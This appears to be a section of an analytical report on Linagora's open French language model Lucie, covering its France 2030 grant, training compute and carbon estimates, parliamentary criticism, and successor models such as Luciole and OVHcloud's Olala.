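The €54 billion often quoted for France 2030 is the size of the whole programme and does not show how much Lucie received. According to a French government presentation, the total combines €34 billion announced in October 2021 with €20 billion from an earlier investment plan, and half of the money is reserved for cutting carbon emissions.

Sugy reported that Linagora won its support through one of the programme's calls for projects. The OECD's *Digital Commons for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes what was probably the same call, meant to make AI data, models and tools easier to share and reuse. Bpifrance, the public investment bank, administers the grant. Hunter dates the project from September 2024 to August 2026.

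Neither Hunter's talks nor OpenLLM France's website gives the amount. Even the total would not show what Linagora received, because the project has nine official partners, including CEA, LORIA, IDRIS and Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne University. People who call the money well or badly spent therefore do so without knowing the most important figure.

It is also unclear how much of the grant went into Lucie itself. Gouvert and colleagues describe the funded project as "recently begun" and say they are using it to build aligned versions of the model with a larger group of partners. The government also required a focus on education. But in the same paper they thank the project for its support, and the first four months of the grant coincided with the main training run, so the grant may have paid some salaries then. It cannot have paid for the planning and data collection that Linagora had already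 done by early 2024.

### GPU-hours and carbon

Lucie's builders have given three different figures for its computing time. Gouvert and colleagues report about 500,000 GPU-hours for the main run, OpenLLM-France's model card for the base model gives about 550,000, and Léobet and colleagues report 574,564.

The two short phases after the main run probably took only about 3,500 GPU-hours together, too few to explain the difference. Rounding, restarts and test runs may account for the rest. Even the highest figure is probably too low for the whole project, because Léobet and colleagues did not separately count failed runs or the experiments before the final run.

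The two published carbon estimates differ by more than the hours do:

| | Gouvert and colleagues | Léobet and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPU-hours | 500,000 | 574,564 |
| Carbon dioxide equivalent per GPU-hour | 25.7 g | 36.7 g |
| Total | 12.85 tonnes | 21.1 tonnes |

Gouvert and colleagues multiplied their hours by an emissions rate that GENCI supplied. Léobet and colleagues calculated a new rate from the annual emissions of the H100 processors and the equipment around them. Electricity accounts for 223.5 tonnes a year. Most of the other 194.2 tonnes comes from manufacturing emissions, which the researchers spread over the working life of each type of equipment, from 9 years for storage to 25 for the power supply. They then divided the total by the 11.39 million GPU-hours that the machine delivers in a year.

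By the same method, about 11.3 of Lucie's 21.1 tonnes come from electricity and 9.8 from manufacturing and smaller sources such as refrigerant leaks. The electricity part alone is lower than the first estimate, despite the extra hours, so the second estimate is higher mainly because it includes emissions from manufacturing the hardware.

The assessment is detailed but not independent. Pierre-François Lavallée works at IDRIS and Jean-Pierre Lorré at Linagora, while Marc Léobet is from Mens Data. Bpifrance funded the work through the same project, and no outside body has formally reviewed it. The assessment gives an uncertainty of about 20% for its method, which would put the total between 17 and 25 tonnes. Its figure for the emissions from making each processor comes from Nvidia and covers only part of the process.

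Gouvert and colleagues compare Lucie's carbon footprint of 12.85 tonnes with 31 tonnes for Llama 2 and 390 for Llama 3. Léobet and colleagues are more careful and decline to claim that Lucie was more efficient. The Llama 2 figure leaves out manufacturing, and Meta used different processors and a different amount of text. Lucie also benefited from France's largely nuclear electricity, which would have lowered the footprint of any model trained there.

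### Two questions in the National Assembly

On 4 February 2025, ten days after lucie.chat closed, the official journal published written questions about it from two deputies. Both belong to the Rassemblement National, Marine Le Pen's party, but their complaints were quite different.

In *Intelligence artificielle : échec d'une plateforme* (question 3723), written to the minister for AI and digital affairs, the deputy Lionel Tivoli called the project a waste of public money at a time of tight budgets and a sign that France and Europe were falling behind. He did not name Lucie or Linagora, but his description clearly refers to them. He asked whether the minister would review how the state selects and funds such projects, compete more ambitiously with American and Chinese companies, and end the state's partnerships with the company.

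Tivoli gave no figure for the money wasted. The comparison with the United States was also loose, because private companies, not the country, planned the $500 billion investment that the question cites, and President Trump announced it with them. The request for a review of the selection process is stronger, since GENCI's selection did not assess whether a chatbot was ready for the public.

Sabatou (question 3770) wrote to the education minister and was more forgiving about the errors, calling them normal in a test version and Lucie no worse than earlier models at the same stage. Sabatou objected on ideological grounds, writing that Lucie had defended communism and its totalitarian regimes, that it lacked filters on sensitive historical subjects, and that its programmers had written these biases into its code. Sabatou named CNRS and Paris 1 as supporters of the project and asked what the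 ministry would do about ideology in research and higher education.

The complaint about filters fits the other evidence, since the chatbot would also speak as Adolf Hitler on request. The claim about the code is wrong, because a model picks up such leanings from its training text and example answers, not from its code. Lucie's builders could still have introduced a political bias through their choice of text, deliberately or not. Sabatou quotes no replies, so readers cannot tell whether Lucie praised communist regimes without being asked to or because a user requested it. Because the model and most of its data are public, a researcher could test for a consistent lean by asking matched questions about left-wing and right-wing regimes.

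Ministers are supposed to answer written questions within two months. According to the parliamentary record, Tivoli's still had no answer in May 2025, and Sabatou's had none in November. The ministers may have replied later.

### A research project or a product

The builders' main defence is that people judged a research project as if it were a finished product. Gouvert and colleagues write that they "did not set out" to make a general chat assistant like ChatGPT. They say that they lacked the means to collect enough good examples for preference alignment, and that they released Lucie so that others could start using its components. Later that year, in *Construire des LLM de taille moyenne véritablement ouverts, centrés sur le français*, Hunter (2025) advised anyone building an open French model to warn the world that it was not a French ChatGPT, and added a winking face.

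The model, the dataset and the code survived the closure of the website, and researchers have since used Lucie in their own comparisons. This is a good answer to the charge that the training run was wasted, but direct use is modest. In August 2026, OpenLLM-France's page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, showed about 4,100 downloads for the training dataset and 835 for the base model. These counts normally cover the previous 30 days, a period in which the most popular open models get millions of downloads. The dataset was downloaded about five times as often as the base model, half the ratio that Maudet claimed.

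The defence is weaker for the chatbot. Linagora chose to open a public website, and a person who types a question into one reasonably expects a usable answer. The project was also partly commercial. In the same paper, Gouvert and colleagues mention "our initial commercial deployments" of Lucie, for which they had partnered with Exaion, a company that runs models on recycled processors. This was not improper, since Lucie's licence lets anyone use it commercially, but it fits poorly with Linagora's statement of 25 January, which described Lucie as only an academic research project.

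### Should the state fund, buy or adapt?

A ministry that only wanted a good French chatbot in early 2025 would have done better to buy one. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model was clearly better than Lucie in French, and Mistral also offered larger models. The state was already backing the company through its investment bank, Bpifrance. According to Bpifrance (2025), the bank took part in Mistral's 2023 funding round and in funding rounds for two other AI developers, Poolside and H. By the end of 2024, it had directly invested more than €1 billion in companies that build AI or build it into their products.

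Buying from Mistral would not have produced what OpenLLM-France set out to make. Gouvert and colleagues did not know how much text Mistral had used to train its 7-billion-parameter model, or which text. Researchers need that information to study how training data shapes a model, and companies need it to check their legal position. A public research grant makes more sense for building a model whose training data is public than for competing with Mistral's products.

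Adapting existing models takes less computing time than training one from scratch. GENCI reports that the Vigogne team adapted five model architectures to French in less than half the computing time used for Lucie. Hunter's objections about research and know-how still apply, but the regional test by Almeida Carneiro and colleagues gives no reason to expect better knowledge of France from a model trained from scratch.

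Training a model from scratch is also limited by the shortage of good French text, of which Hunter's team had about 725 billion tokens. To match the 15 trillion tokens behind Llama 3 and keep a third of them French, a developer would need about 5 trillion French tokens, and so would have to train on the team's whole French collection nearly seven times. Each repetition teaches a model less than new text would. Hunter concedes that it is "difficult to imagine" a very long training run with a large share of French.

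Politicians usually give a different reason for funding domestic models. In June 2026, Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu announced another €655 million of public investment in AI and said that France must not depend on partners who could cut off its access, according to Modern Ghana's *France powers ahead in AI development, with more funding, public service tools*. This is a strong argument against relying on a foreign company's online service, but a weaker one against adapting a model that France has already downloaded, because nobody can cut off access to it. A foreign company could still refuse to release its next model, and then France would need people who know how to train their own. On this view, what the Lucie team learned matters more than Lucie's scores.

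### Luciole and OVHcloud's models

Lucie's successor, the Luciole family, offers some evidence about that know-how. OpenLLM-France trained it on Jean Zay in three sizes, with 1, 8 and 23 billion parameters. Hunter reports that the training text had 5 trillion tokens, about 30% of them French, and added Portuguese, Dutch and Arabic to Lucie's languages. The team introduced mathematics and reasoning in stages during pretraining and left out text under non-commercial licences, some of which it had used to train Lucie.

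OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-1B-Base* reports about 42,000 GPU-hours of computing for the smallest model, and its *Model Card for Luciole-8B-Base* reports about 237,000 for the middle one. The middle model therefore processed more than three times as many tokens per GPU-hour as Lucie, despite being slightly larger. Some of that gain came from Nvidia's newer training software, lower-precision arithmetic, and a design that handles long texts with less computation. At the carbon rate that Léobet and colleagues calculated, training the middle model would have produced about 9 tonnes.

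Luciole also ranked well in the test by Almeida Carneiro and colleagues at École Polytechnique, which has a laboratory among the OpenLLM France project's partners. OpenLLM-France credits France 2030 with funding the tuned 8-billion-parameter version of Luciole, which had the preference alignment that Lucie lacked. So the grant paid for the stage of training that Gouvert and colleagues had said it would fund, but for a new model.

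By December 2026 Linagora was promoting AI mainly as part of its office software. Goodtech's *Le code est ouvert, mais qui tient les clés ?* (2026) describes the company's programme for a Paris trade fair on 9 and 10 December. Goodtech's menus link to Linagora's products and recruitment page, so the article is best read as the company's own account. Linagora planned to demonstrate its workplace suite, its meeting transcription tool and OpenRag, its software for answering questions from an organisation's documents. It was also promoting an alliance to make European office programs work together as an alternative to Microsoft 365. Maudet was to speak about collaboration with AI that its users control. Linagora already knew these markets, and none of them depends on Lucie competing with ChatGPT.

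The French cloud company OVHcloud plans to spend between €150 million and €200 million on its own family of language models, ICTjournal's *OVHcloud investit jusqu'à 200 millions d'euros dans ses propres LLM* (2026) reported in June, citing Reuters. It wants to become Europe's second-largest developer of language models after Mistral. To get started, it bought DragonLLM, a start-up that had already pretrained a model on Jupiter, a European public supercomputer in Germany. So even a privately funded effort of this size has relied partly on a public machine.

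OVHcloud released its first model, Olala mini, on 19 November 2026. It has 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion at a time, so it can run on modest equipment. In *'gégé' teste pour vous Olala, le LLM de OVH* (2026), gUI got 10 to 15 tokens a second from a processor more than ten years old. LeMagIT's *LLM : avec Olala, OVH se prépare* (2026) reports that the search engine Qwant was already using the model and that two much larger projects are to follow.

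Olala weakens the case for spending public money just to get a small French model that anyone can download, because the company OVHcloud has now supplied one. But OVHcloud published only the parameters, not the training data or code. Researchers who want to know what a French model was trained on still have to turn to publicly supported projects such as Lucie and Luciole.
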